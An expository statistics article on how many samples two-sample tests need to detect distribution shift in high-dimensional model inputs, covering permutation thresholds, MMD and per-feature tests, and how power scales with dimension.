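# How Many Samples It Takes to Detect Distribution Shift in High-Dimensional Inputs

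## What a shift test does and what its power means

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to develop a machine learning model and the inputs it receives in use. For example, a photo classifier may start to receive pictures from a new camera, or a text model may receive messages in a new dialect. Shift often lowers accuracy. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and ran them on another with matching classes. The accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, fell from 98% to 84%. Developers can't observe such a drop directly in deployment, because correct labels arrive late or never. But they have the inputs immediately, and inputs are all they need for a two-sample test, a procedure that decides from two sets of data whether they come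 from the same distribution.

The running example is an image classifier. Each input is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10 has this format and is one of the image collections on which *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared shift detectors. An engineer can also test an internal representation of the picture. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 reduces it to 768 numbers before its last layer, and text encoders the size of BERT-base produce vectors of the same length. The dimension, d, is how many numbers represent each input. The engineer keeps a reference sample of N inputs from the distribution the developers built the model for, and gathers the latest m inputs into a deployment window. When N and m are equal, n stands for both.

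The reference sample comes from a distribution P and the window from a distribution Q. The null hypothesis is P = Q, and the alternative is P ≠ Q. A test's level is a cap on the probability that it reports a shift when there is none. Its power is the probability that it reports a shift of a stated kind and size when that shift is present. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) gives compact formal definitions of both. The level must hold for every possible P, while power is defined for a particular pair (P, Q). An engineer can therefore ask for a 5% level and get it without knowing anything about the data, but a target of 80% power is meaningful only for a specified shift.

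### Setting the threshold by shuffling

Suppose some statistic T grows as the two samples look less alike. How large must T be before the alarm goes off? The permutation test finds the threshold from the data themselves, and Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, set out the recipe:

1. Compute T for the real reference sample and the real window.
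2. Pool all N + m inputs, shuffle them, label the first N "reference" and the rest "window", and compute T again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times.
4. Report a shift if the real T lies far enough in the upper tail of the shuffled values.

For the last step, *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the p-value (1 + R)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and R is the number of those whose T is at least as large as the real one. The test reports a shift when the p-value is 5% or less. Adding 1 to both counts treats the real labelling as one more draw.

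That bookkeeping makes the level exact in finite samples. If P = Q, the pooled inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. As *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains, the shuffled statistic then has the same distribution as the original one, so the real T has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. The argument doesn't depend on the dimension or the sample size, so it holds for ten pictures of 3,072 numbers each as well as for a million single readings. It does need exchangeability, which consecutive video frames lack. Shuffling them breaks up the correlation between neighbouring frames, which makes the threshold too low and false alarms more frequent.

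Adding a shuffle can lower the test's power. At a 5% level, the real T must beat all 19 shuffled values when B = 19 but all 20 when B = 20, which is harder. Cha and colleagues prove that such drops keep recurring as B grows, and they recommend values for which (B + 1) times the level is a whole number, such as 19, 99 or 999. By their bound, however, going from 99 to 100 shuffles lowers power by at most 0.9 of a percentage point.

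### Maximum mean discrepancy, by hand

The recipe still lacks a statistic. A popular one is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are. The usual Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²). It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth γ sets the distance at which the fall happens. In the form that Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, derive, the squared MMD consists of three averages:

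MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the third is the average similarity between them. If P = Q, all three averages are equal and the sum is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the sum is zero only if P = Q. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, the sum is zero whenever P and Q have the same mean and variance, even if they differ in other ways.

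The estimate of MMD² from data replaces each expectation with an average over pairs, leaving out the pairing of a point with itself. Suppose the reference sample is the numbers 0 and 1, the window is 3 and 4, and γ = 2. Points at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 then have similarities 0.779, 0.368, 0.105 and 0.018. Each sample has one internal pair, at distance 1. The four pairs across the samples are at distances 3, 4, 2 and 3, and their average similarity is 0.149. The estimate is therefore 0.779 + 0.779 − 2 × 0.149 = 1.26. The arithmetic is the same for pictures, since the kernel depends only on the distance between two vectors.

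Four points can split into two pairs in just three ways, so the permutation test can run through all of them:

| Division | Within first pair | Within second pair | Between pairs | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4}, the real one | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.149 | 1.26 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 4} | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.486 | −0.76 |
| {0, 4} and {1, 3} | 0.018 | 0.368 | 0.442 | −0.50 |

Negative values are expected, because an unbiased estimate of a quantity that can be zero must sometimes fall below zero. The value 1.26 means little on its own, because multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant. The test uses only its rank, which here is first. Even so, the test cannot report a shift at the 5% level. Either pair can be the "reference", so each division arises from two labellings and the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. The smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, with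 three points per sample, and 2/70, or about 0.03, with four. A full permutation test with MMD and equal samples therefore needs at least four inputs in each sample to report a shift at this level, however large the shift is.

### One feature at a time

An older approach tests each feature separately. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares, at every value z, the share of each sample that lies at or below z, and its statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. In the toy example D is 1, because all of the reference sample and none of the window lies at or below z = 1.

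A picture has 3,072 features and therefore 3,072 such tests. If each ran at a 5% level, about 154 of them would report a shift even when there was none. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, K, so the procedure reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K, or about 0.000016 for 3,072 features. The chance that at least one test gives a false alarm is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the overall false alarm rate is at most 5% no matter how the features depend on one another.

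The correction increases the required sample size less than that number suggests. With n inputs per sample, a standard large-sample approximation puts the p-value of a gap D near 2·exp(−nD²). An observed gap of 0.2 is significant at the 5% level with 93 inputs per sample and at the corrected level with 293, roughly three times as many. This factor grows only with the logarithm of K. If the samples are very small, however, the corrected test can never detect a shift. With nine inputs in each, even complete separation of a feature gives a p-value of 0.00004, which is above the corrected threshold.

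The more serious weakness is that feature-by-feature tests miss changes in dependence. If two features become correlated but keep their individual distributions, none of these tests can detect the change. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) shows this on synthetic data streams in which only the relation between the features and a class label changes. When features and label were tested jointly, kernel and projection tests detected the change in all five families of streams, but the corrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov test missed it entirely in two. The weakness mattered less on images. Rabanser and colleagues ran both kinds of test on raw pixels and averaged the results over many simulated shifts. With 1,000 test images, the per-pixel test detected 54% of cases and MMD detected 55%. The results were probably close because noise, rotation and zoom change individual pixels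 as well as the relations between them.

### Why "how many samples?" has no answer yet

Both statistics give consistent tests, meaning that for any fixed P ≠ Q, the power tends to one as the sample sizes grow without limit. The permutation test with a Gaussian-kernel MMD is one example. Consistency does not guarantee high power in practice, where an engineer has a fixed n and does not know the shift.

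In the simplest case, the mean of one feature moves by Ψ standard deviations, and the engineer knows in advance which feature to watch and in which direction it will move. For a one-sided 5% level and 80% power, each sample then needs about 12.4/Ψ² inputs. That is 50 inputs for a shift of half a standard deviation, 1,237 for a tenth and about 124,000 for a hundredth. Because Ψ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed sample size gives 80% power against every possible shift.

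A test can have low power even when P and Q differ enormously, so ruling out tiny differences does not guarantee detection. A construction by Gretton and colleagues shows this. Suppose a million pictures are drawn from P and stored, and Q picks at random from the store. If P is continuous, Q differs from it as much as two distributions can, because P gives the store probability zero. Yet a window of 1,000 draws from Q contains no repeated picture with probability 0.61 (the paper prints a bound of 0.63, but the product tends to e^(−1/2)). A window without repeats looks exactly like 1,000 fresh draws from P, so any test flags it only at the test's false-alarm rate. The power of any 5% test, whatever statistic it uses, is therefore at most 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.05, or about 42%, averaged over possible stores. With a hundred million stored pictures, the maximum drops to 5.5%, hardly better than raising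 alarms at random.

A claim about power therefore has to specify the alternative. In the simulation procedure that Reddi and colleagues describe, the experimenter first picks P, Q and a sample size, then draws fresh samples many times, runs the test on each draw and calculates the share of draws that raise an alarm. That share depends on the choice of Q.

### Batches and single inputs

A second family of methods, called outlier or out-of-distribution detection, scores how unusual each input looks and raises an alarm on high scores. Rabanser and colleagues note that this is the same problem as shift detection when the window holds one input. The two problems soon diverge as the window grows. For the earlier shift of half a standard deviation, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary inputs flags only 13% of shifted ones, so a single score is very weak evidence of the shift. Comparing 50 inputs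 with 50 detects the same shift four times out of five, because averaging reduces the noise but not the shift. Scoring each input can also catch what a batch test misses, such as one absurd picture among a thousand normal ones.

Almansour and Tonguz tried both single-image scores and batch tests on their aerial photographs. The single-image scores ranked a random shifted picture above a random ordinary one in 71% to 77% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The batch tests generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 32 and 64 pictures, though the Cramér-von Mises test did well even at 16. Their detection rate counts only shifted windows, so it gives the power without the false-alarm rate that should accompany it.

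### What the sample size depends on

The number of inputs a batch test needs depends on the dimension d, the size and form of the shift, the fraction ε of inputs it affects, and the test itself. For a mean shift of fixed length in an unknown direction, this number grows with the square root of d. A shift that affects only some of the inputs is harder to detect than one that affects them all. A shift can also be too small to detect reliably with any amount of data an engineer is likely to collect. Rabanser and colleagues ran tests on a classifier's outputs with 10,000 images and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The tests detected the strongest pixel noise in every run, but they detected the weakest, which was a hundred times smaller, in only 10% of runs.

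The test has to suit the form of the shift. Pullu and colleagues repeated part of those experiments on raw pixels, at 784 and 3,072 dimensions. When noise affected every image, the per-pixel Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reached a median p-value below 5% with 50 images, while MMD needed 1,000. When the shift instead removed one class of images entirely, MMD needed 500 and the per-pixel test needed 10,000. At these sample sizes, the tests detect the shift in about half the runs, so 80% power would take more images.

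## How sample size grows with dimension when the mean shifts

An engineer who knows in advance which feature will move, and in which direction, needs about 12.4/Ψ² inputs per sample to detect a shift of Ψ standard deviations with 80% power. Real inputs have hundreds or thousands of features, and a shift may move any combination of them. The number of extra inputs needed when the combination is unknown is easiest to calculate if only the mean changes. The difference in means, δ, is then a vector with one entry for each of the d features. If the features are uncorrelated and all have the same standard deviation σ in both samples, the covariance matrix is σ²I and the standardised mean shift is Ψ = ‖δ‖/σ, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. A change of half a standard deviation in one feature gives Ψ = 0.5, and so does a change of 0.018 standard deviations in each of 768 features.

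### Measuring the distance between two means

An obvious statistic is the squared distance between the two sample means, ‖X̄ − Ȳ‖², but it is well above zero even without a shift because each coordinate of X̄ − Ȳ contains noise with variance 2σ²/n. On average the squared distance equals ‖δ‖² + 2dσ²/n. With σ = 1, 768 features and 203 inputs per sample, noise contributes an average of 7.6, and a shift of Ψ = 1 adds only 1.

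Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, analysed how a classical test for means loses power in high dimensions, and they proposed a replacement that subtracts an estimate of the noise contribution from the squared distance. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, removed the contribution at its source. They expanded the squared distance into inner products between pairs of inputs and dropped the terms that pair an input with itself:

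T = average of x·x′ + average of y·y′ − 2 × average of x·y

The average value of T is exactly ‖δ‖². The formula for T is the MMD estimate from the previous section with the inner product x·y in place of the Gaussian kernel. Bai and Saranadasa's theory requires d and n to grow in proportion, while Chen and Qin's allows d to be arbitrarily large relative to n and the two samples to have different covariances.

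### The square-root law

Without a shift, the difference between the sample means in one coordinate has variance 2σ²/n, and for Gaussian noise its square has variance 8σ⁴/n². T behaves like a sum of d such squares, so its standard deviation is about √(8d)σ²/n. A shift raises the average of T by ‖δ‖², whatever its direction. Features that don't shift therefore add noise to T but no signal, and the noise grows in proportion to √d.

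The test reports a shift when T exceeds z null standard deviations, where z = 1.645 for a 5% level. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a weak shift, the power is about

Φ(−z + nΨ²/√(8d))

Power reaches 80% when the expression in brackets equals 0.842, which gives n ≈ 7.03√d/Ψ².

This approximation ignores a second source of noise. When the means differ, random error along the direction of the shift makes T vary more, adding 8σ²‖δ‖²/n to its variance. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, include this term. Their power formula, rearranged, is

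Φ( (nΨ²/√8 − z√d) / √(d + nΨ²) )

The formula can be checked by hand for σ = 1, d = 768, Ψ = 1 and n = 203. The null standard deviation of T is 0.386, so the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 0.386 = 0.635. With the shift, T has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.434. The threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below this mean, so T exceeds it 80% of the time.

The formula depends on n and Ψ only through nΨ², so for each dimension the required n is a constant divided by Ψ². The table lists these constants and the required n in two cases, rounded up to a whole number of inputs per sample.

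| Shift | Direction known | d = 32 | d = 768 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any Ψ | 12.4/Ψ² | 48/Ψ² | 203/Ψ² | 398/Ψ² |
| Ψ = 0.5 | 50 | 191 | 813 | 1,593 |
| Ψ = 0.1 | 1,237 | 4,755 | 20,312 | 39,809 |

Quadrupling the dimension from 768 to 3,072 features roughly doubles the required sample size. The size of the shift matters more, because halving Ψ quadruples the required sample size at any dimension. The formula assumes a large d, but it is already close at d = 32, where it gives 48/Ψ² and the exact chi-square calculation for Gaussian inputs with known σ gives about 50/Ψ².

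Ramdas and colleagues distinguish two regimes. When nΨ² is much smaller than d, the weak-shift formula holds and power depends on nΨ²/√d. When nΨ² is much larger than d, the power becomes Φ(√n·Ψ/√8), which does not depend on d. Chen and Qin had missed this change because they interchanged two standard deviations in their derivation, as they confirmed to Ramdas and colleagues by email. The second regime is of little practical use for a monitor with hundreds of features, because the test detects nearly every shift before reaching it. At d = 768, a test with nΨ² = 768 misses only about four shifts in a billion.

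### Why a better test cannot remove the square root

For Gaussian inputs with covariance σ²I, Ramdas and colleagues prove that no statistic can avoid the growth with √d for every direction of shift. Their argument reduces the data to the rescaled difference in means, √(n/2)(X̄ − Ȳ)/σ, which has d coordinates, each with unit variance. The mean of this vector is zero under the null and lies on a sphere of radius √(n/2)·Ψ under the alternative. All points on the sphere are equally plausible, so a test that favoured some directions would lose power in others. The test with the highest power in the worst direction therefore uses only the vector's length. For large d, its power matches the formula above, including the constants.

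This result is for the worst-case direction of shift. An engineer who knows the direction can project each input onto it and test the resulting number. This discards the noise from the other d − 1 directions, so 12.4/Ψ² samples suffice in the first column of the table. Searching all directions takes 16 times as many samples at d = 768 and 32 times as many at d = 3,072.

Kim (2026), in *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors*, shows how the two error rates enter the law. Kim studies a simpler one-sample problem, which asks whether a Gaussian vector with known noise has mean zero. Let α be the level and β the permitted probability of a miss, and define

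J = (1 − α − β) · log[(1 − α)(1 − β)/(αβ)]

For small error rates, J is of the same order as log(1/α) + log(1/β). Up to constant factors, the smallest detectable length of the mean is the larger of (dJ/n²)^(1/4) and (J/n)^(1/2). To detect a mean of fixed length, n must therefore grow like √(dJ) when d is large compared with J, and like J otherwise.

So lowering the false-alarm rate raises the required sample size by a smaller factor in high dimensions, because J is then under a square root. The same is true of the two-sample formulas. At 80% power, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the requirement for a known direction from 12.4/Ψ² to 31/Ψ², a factor of 2.5. For an unknown direction at d = 768, the requirement rises from 203/Ψ² to 321/Ψ², a factor of 1.6.

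### Why Hotelling's test fails

The classical test for a difference in means is Hotelling's T² test, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1931. Up to a constant factor, its statistic is (X̄ − Ȳ)ᵀS⁻¹(X̄ − Ȳ), where X̄ and Ȳ are the sample means and S is the covariance matrix estimated from both samples. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives more weight to differences in directions where the data normally vary little.

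The weighting requires a good estimate of the covariance. For 768 features, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. With n inputs in each sample, S has no inverse unless 2n − 2 is at least d, so computing the test requires at least 385 inputs per sample. For a shift of Ψ = 1, the Chen-Qin test reaches 80% power with far fewer inputs per sample.

Just above that minimum, S can be inverted, but the inverse is very inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and d is half the total number of inputs. By a standard result on large random matrices, the variances of S along its principal axes then range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting S therefore gives some directions about 34 times the weight of others, solely because of sampling error.

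The resulting loss of power has a simple form. *Testing the equality of multivariate means when p>n* states the large-sample power of Hotelling's test for the case where the dimension is a fixed fraction of the total sample; *Testing the equality of multivariate means when p>n* (2019) writes it for general sample shares. With equal samples and covariance σ²I, it reduces to

Φ(−z + √(1 − d/(2n)) · nΨ²/√(8d))

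This is the weak-shift formula from before with its signal multiplied by √(1 − d/(2n)), which falls to zero as d approaches the total number of inputs, 2n. At d = 768 and Ψ = 1, Hotelling's test needs about 466 inputs per sample, while the same approximation gives 195 for the Chen-Qin test. At Ψ = 0.1 both need about 19,500, with Hotelling's test needing only 1% more. Consistent with these figures, *The decomposite T²-test when the dimension is large* (2024) concludes that Hotelling's test is asymptotically optimal when d/n tends to zero but not when d/n tends to a constant between zero and one, and that regularising S does not restore optimality.

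The weighting in Hotelling's test is useful when features are correlated and data is plentiful. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the noise in the Chen-Qin statistic is √(8·tr(Σ²))/n, where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared entries of Σ. If every pair among 768 features has a correlation of 0.1, this noise is 2.9 times as large as for uncorrelated features. Detecting a weak shift that leaves the features' common movement unchanged then takes roughly three times as many inputs. Hotelling's test avoids most of this increase by giving the common movement less weight, provided n is large enough to estimate Σ.

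Strong correlation also changes the shape of the noise distribution. Chen and Qin's normal threshold is valid only when no small set of directions dominates the variance. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Test for Elliptical Symmetry Distribution* (2026) reviews work showing that, under strong dependence, the correct null distribution is often a mixture of chi-square variables. In the extreme case where one common factor causes all the noise, a normal threshold set for 5% gives false alarms about 7% of the time. A permutation threshold avoids this error because it uses the data's own correlations.

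### Kernel tests match the mean-only test

A monitor that tests only means will miss every other kind of change, so an engineer would usually prefer a general test such as MMD. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, MMD with a Gaussian kernel has the same power in the high-dimensional limit as the Chen-Qin test of means when only the mean changes. The same is true of a family of statistics based on the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between points in different samples minus the average distance between points within each sample.

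This happens because distances in high dimensions are nearly all alike. For Gaussian inputs with σ = 1 and 768 features, the squared distance between two inputs from the same sample averages 1,536 with a standard deviation of 78, or about 5%. Over such a narrow range, the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²) is nearly linear in the squared distance. If it were exactly linear, the constant and the squared lengths of the individual inputs would cancel in the MMD formula, leaving only the inner products, and MMD² would be a multiple of T. The multiple doesn't matter because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

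The theorem has five main conditions:

- The samples share a covariance matrix, and each input is a linear combination of variables whose moments up to total order eight factor as they would under independence.
- No few directions dominate the variance, and distances between inputs concentrate around their average.
- The shift is weak. With covariance σ²I, Ψ² must be small compared with √d.
- The sample does not grow too fast relative to the dimension. With covariance σ²I and the best-behaved inputs, n must grow more slowly than d^1.5.
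- The squared bandwidth γ² grows faster than the typical squared distance between inputs, which is 2dσ² for covariance σ²I.

The last condition excludes the most common default, the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of inputs. This makes γ² about equal to 2dσ², which is on the boundary. The ordinary energy distance is also on the boundary. For both, the evidence comes from simulations. Ramdas and colleagues set n = d, varied d from 40 to 200, and shifted the mean by Ψ = 1 in Gaussian data, with matched shifts in Laplace, beta and mixture distributions. With 100 repetitions per setting, each power estimate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The power curves for the Chen-Qin test, the energy distance and MMD at three bandwidths coincided. The curves also coincided when they fixed d at 40 and raised n, which suggests that the condition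 on sample growth is stronger than necessary.

In these simulations, power rose with dimension because n grew in proportion to d, while the n needed to maintain a given power grows only as √d. For the Gaussian case, the formula gives 66% power at d = 40 and 99% at d = 200.

The equality applies to the full MMD estimate, which compares every pair of inputs and so takes time proportional to n². Gretton and colleagues also proposed a faster version that uses each input only once and takes time proportional to n, but for a weak shift it needs about 49.5·d/Ψ⁴ inputs per sample. At d = 768 and Ψ = 1, that is about 38,000 inputs, compared with 203 for the full estimate. In the simulations with n = d, the faster version's power did not rise with dimension, and the power calculated from the formula is near 10% at every dimension.

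One compromise is to split the data into B blocks, run the full test in each and average the results. For a given n, this cuts the computing time by a factor of B. But detecting a weak shift with the same power then requires √B times as many inputs, which brings the computing time back up to that of the full test without blocks. The blocks still reduce memory use.

### Accurate estimates and weak tests

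A kernel test has to distinguish MMD² from zero, so its performance depends on both the error of the MMD² estimate and the true MMD², which varies with the dimension d. For a bounded kernel, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n at a rate that does not depend on d. This well-known result seems to contradict the square-root law, and Reddi and colleagues identify it as the source of a common but mistaken belief that kernel tests work equally well in any dimension.

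For a mean shift with covariance σ²I and the median heuristic, they find MMD² is approximately Ψ²/(e(d + 2)), which equals 0.00048 at d = 768 and Ψ = 1. With 203 inputs per sample and 95% confidence, the dimension-free error bound they quote is 1.3. This bound is valid but thousands of times larger than the MMD² to be detected.

Reddi and colleagues attribute the loss of power to this shrinking signal. The shrinkage alone can't explain the loss, because the actual noise in the estimate is far below the bound and shrinks too. With 203 inputs per sample, the null standard deviation is about 0.00018, small enough to detect the shift in 80% of runs. Power falls because the signal shrinks faster than the noise. From 32 to 3,072 dimensions, the signal falls about ninetyfold, while at a fixed n the noise falls only about tenfold. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as 1/√d, which matches the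 power formula.

Estimating the mean shift δ takes more inputs than detecting it. Estimating δ with a typical error no larger than its own length takes about 2d/Ψ² inputs per sample, or 1,536 at d = 768 and Ψ = 1, while detecting that δ is not zero takes 203. Reddi and colleagues suggest that familiarity with this case misleads people about MMD, where a small estimation error is easy to achieve but detection is difficult.

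### Fair comparisons across dimensions

In a simulation, power can rise, fall or stay level with dimension, depending on how the experimenter extends the shift to new features. Suppose P is a Gaussian centred at the origin with σ = 1, and in one dimension Q has its mean at 1. In d dimensions, the mean of Q could be (1, 0, …, 0), which keeps Ψ at 1, or (1, 1, …, 1), which makes Ψ equal to √d. In the second case, each added feature adds evidence of the shift, so by the square-root law the required n falls as d grows. At d = 768, four inputs per sample, the minimum for a permutation test, are then ample.

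Reddi and colleagues found that earlier work on MMD had made both choices without justifying either. Dimension had little effect on power in simulations that moved every coordinate, but power fell quickly with dimension in those that moved only one. To make comparisons fair, Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between P and Q constant. The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio per input, which measures how quickly evidence accumulates for someone who knows both distributions. For two Gaussians with covariance σ²I it equals Ψ²/2, although Ramdas and colleagues give it as Ψ². Shifting the mean by (1, 0, …, 0) keeps the divergence at 1/2 in every dimension, while shifting it by (1, 1, …, 1) raises the divergence to d/2.

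Under this rule, Reddi and colleagues simulated Gaussian data with a Gaussian kernel and bandwidths from 1 to d. Power fell with dimension at every bandwidth, and the median heuristic gave the highest power. Power also fell with dimension for Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel. In that case, the median heuristic makes MMD² shrink exponentially with a power of the dimension, and bandwidths of d or d² gave higher power.

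The later lower bound shows that these curves fall because the problem gets harder, not because kernel tests are bad in high dimensions, at least for covariance σ²I. A constant KL divergence fixes the difficulty for someone who knows P and Q, which is the case shown in the 12.4/Ψ² column of the table. A monitor also has to search for the direction of the shift, and the search becomes harder with every added feature. At a fixed n, no test can keep its power constant for all directions as the dimension grows, so a curve that falls at the rate of the square-root law is the best possible worst-case result. The fair comparison is still useful because it stops an experimenter from hiding the difficulty of the search by letting the shift grow with dimension.

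Theoretical results still often assume that the shift grows with dimension. *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026) proves that the power of its tests tends to one as d increases at a fixed sample size. The theorem requires the squared difference in means, or the difference in total variance, to grow in proportion to d, which is the (1, 1, …, 1) kind of alternative. According to the paper, its tests may also succeed against weaker shifts if the signal still outgrows the noise. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026) also warns that kernel and distance tests can lose power with dimension when the information separating P and Q stays comparable. An engineer who reads that a test improves with dimension should check how Ψ changes as d increases.

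### Shifts confined to a few features

The mean (1, 0, …, 0) also shifts only one feature, which the KL divergence does not capture. Tests based on distances give the same result when the data are rotated, so this shift is as hard for them to detect as one of the same length spread over all features. A test that examines one feature at a time performs very differently in the two cases.

Suppose the engineer runs a two-sided test on the mean of each feature, with known σ and a Bonferroni correction. At d = 768, the threshold for each test is 3.99 standard deviations. If the whole shift is in one feature, that feature crosses the threshold with 80% probability at 47/Ψ² inputs per sample. If the shift is spread evenly, each feature moves by only Ψ/√768, or about 0.036Ψ, and noise must add enough to that shift to push at least one feature past the threshold. For independent Gaussian features,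 this happens with 80% probability at about 1,960/Ψ² inputs per sample.

| Inputs per sample, times Ψ² | d = 32 | d = 768 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen-Qin test, any direction | 48 | 203 | 398 |
| Per-feature tests, one feature moves | 32 | 47 | 53 |
| Per-feature tests, all features move equally | 146 | 1,960 | 6,560 |

When only one feature shifts, increasing the number of features from 768 to 3,072 adds just 6/Ψ² to the number of inputs the per-feature tests need. The lower bound allows this slow growth because it applies to the worst direction, and a shift along one axis is especially easy for these tests to detect. When the shift is spread evenly over all 768 features, the per-feature tests need nearly ten times as many inputs as the Chen-Qin test. The two approaches need the same number of inputs when the shift is spread evenly over about 13 of the 768 features.

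Whether a shift changes a few features or many depends on its cause and on the representation. A dead sensor pixel changes three of the 3,072 numbers in a colour picture, so per-feature tests on raw pixels are well suited to detecting it. A brighter lamp changes nearly all of them. The same dead pixel may change many of the 768 numbers in an internal representation, because each of those numbers depends on many pixels.

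An engineer who doesn't know in advance which test suits the shift can run both, each at half the permitted false-alarm rate. At d = 768, the Chen-Qin test at a 2.5% level needs 229/Ψ² inputs for 80% power instead of 203/Ψ², and the per-feature tests need 50/Ψ² instead of 47/Ψ² for a shift in one feature. Running both therefore takes 13% more data in the first case and 7% more in the second than running only the better-suited test. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Test for Elliptical Symmetry Distribution* describes a more refined approach, a 2016 test that combines a family of statistics ranging between these two extremes.

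Recent work also looks for a different kind of sparsity, in the coefficients of a logistic regression. *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression* (Das, Das and Dutta, 2026) fits a regression that predicts which sample each input came from. It proves that the two means are equal exactly when all the coefficients of the ideal regression are zero. The test first selects features with the lasso, a penalised fit that sets most coefficients to zero. It then refits the regression on those features without the penalty and reports a shift if any coefficient is large enough.

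For Gaussian data with a common covariance Σ, the ideal coefficients are β = Σ⁻¹δ up to sign, so β can be sparse even when δ is not. Suppose every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5 and only the first coefficient is non-zero. The means of all the other features then shift by half as much as the first, but the regression needs only the first feature to separate the samples.

When few coefficients are non-zero, Das and colleagues prove that their test detects coefficients of size √(log d/n), and that no test can improve on this rate for Gaussian data in the class they study. The required n therefore grows as log d divided by the square of the smallest non-zero coefficient. The result depends on several conditions, including a limit on how strongly the irrelevant features correlate with the relevant ones. The false-alarm guarantee is weaker than a permutation test's. It holds only as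 n grows, because it relies on the lasso selecting no features when the means are equal.

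## What kernel tests stop detecting as dimension grows

When only the means shift, MMD with a Gaussian kernel has about the same power in high dimensions as the Chen-Qin test, which compares only means. Engineers choose kernel tests because they can detect any kind of change, but in high dimensions these tests respond mainly to means and only weakly to anything else. They remain consistent, so at a fixed dimension they will always detect a fixed shift given enough data. The amount needed depends on what changed, and some changes that would be obvious to anyone who knew what to look for take millions of inputs to detect.

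### How a kernel becomes a straight line

MMD resembles a test of means because high-dimensional inputs are all nearly the same distance apart, which makes the kernel almost linear in squared distance. For d independent Gaussian features, the relative spread of the squared distance is √(2/d), or 25% at 32 features, 5.1% at 768 and 2.6% at 3,072. Statisticians call this shrinking spread "distance concentration".

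Under the median heuristic, the Gaussian kernel is exp(−s), where s is the squared distance divided by its typical value. At d = 768, s is usually within about 0.05 of 1. In a Taylor expansion around s = 1, a deviation of that size changes the kernel by 5.1% through the linear term, 0.13% through the quadratic term, and 0.002% through the cubic term.

Only a change in means affects the linear part. A change in correlations, or in the shape of one feature's distribution, affects only the curvature or still smaller terms. For a typical pair of inputs, the curvature contributes about 40 times less than the linear part at 768 features and about 80 times less at 3,072.

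Squared distances concentrate less when features are strongly correlated. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the relative spread of the squared distance is √(2·tr(Σ²))/tr(Σ), where the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the feature variances. With 768 features and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the spread is 71%. Squared distances then vary about as much as they would with four independent features, and the kernel is far from linear over that range.

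### The expansion, term by term

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, work out what each term of this series can detect. They write the kernel as f(‖x − y‖²/γ²), with f(s) = exp(−s) in the Gaussian case, and expand f around a typical value for each kind of pair:

- τ_P = 2tr(Σ_P)/γ² for two inputs from P
- τ_Q = 2tr(Σ_Q)/γ² for two inputs from Q
- τ_PQ = (tr(Σ_P) + tr(Σ_Q) + ‖δ‖²)/γ² for one input from each, where δ is the difference in means

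The constant term is f(τ_P) + f(τ_Q) − 2f(τ_PQ). For the usual kernels, it is nonzero whenever P and Q differ in mean or total variance.

The first-order term has mean zero, so it contributes only noise. When the shift is weak, almost all of this noise comes from inner products between centred inputs, as in the Chen-Qin statistic, and its standard deviation is of order 1/(n√d). Two more noise terms appear when the means or the total variances differ.

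The second-order term comes from the curvature. If the means and total variances agree, its average is

2f″(τ)‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖²/γ⁴

where ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the difference and τ is the common typical value. This is the first term that responds to correlations. The sum of squared entries can grow at most in proportion to d under Yan and Zhang's assumptions, and γ² grows in proportion to d under the median heuristic, so the term is at most of order 1/d.

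Later terms depend on higher moments, which are averages of products of three or more centred features. A feature's skewness, for example, is a third moment. MMD² is at most of order 1/d² if P and Q first differ in their third or fourth moments, and at most of order 1/d⁴ if they first differ in their fifth or sixth.

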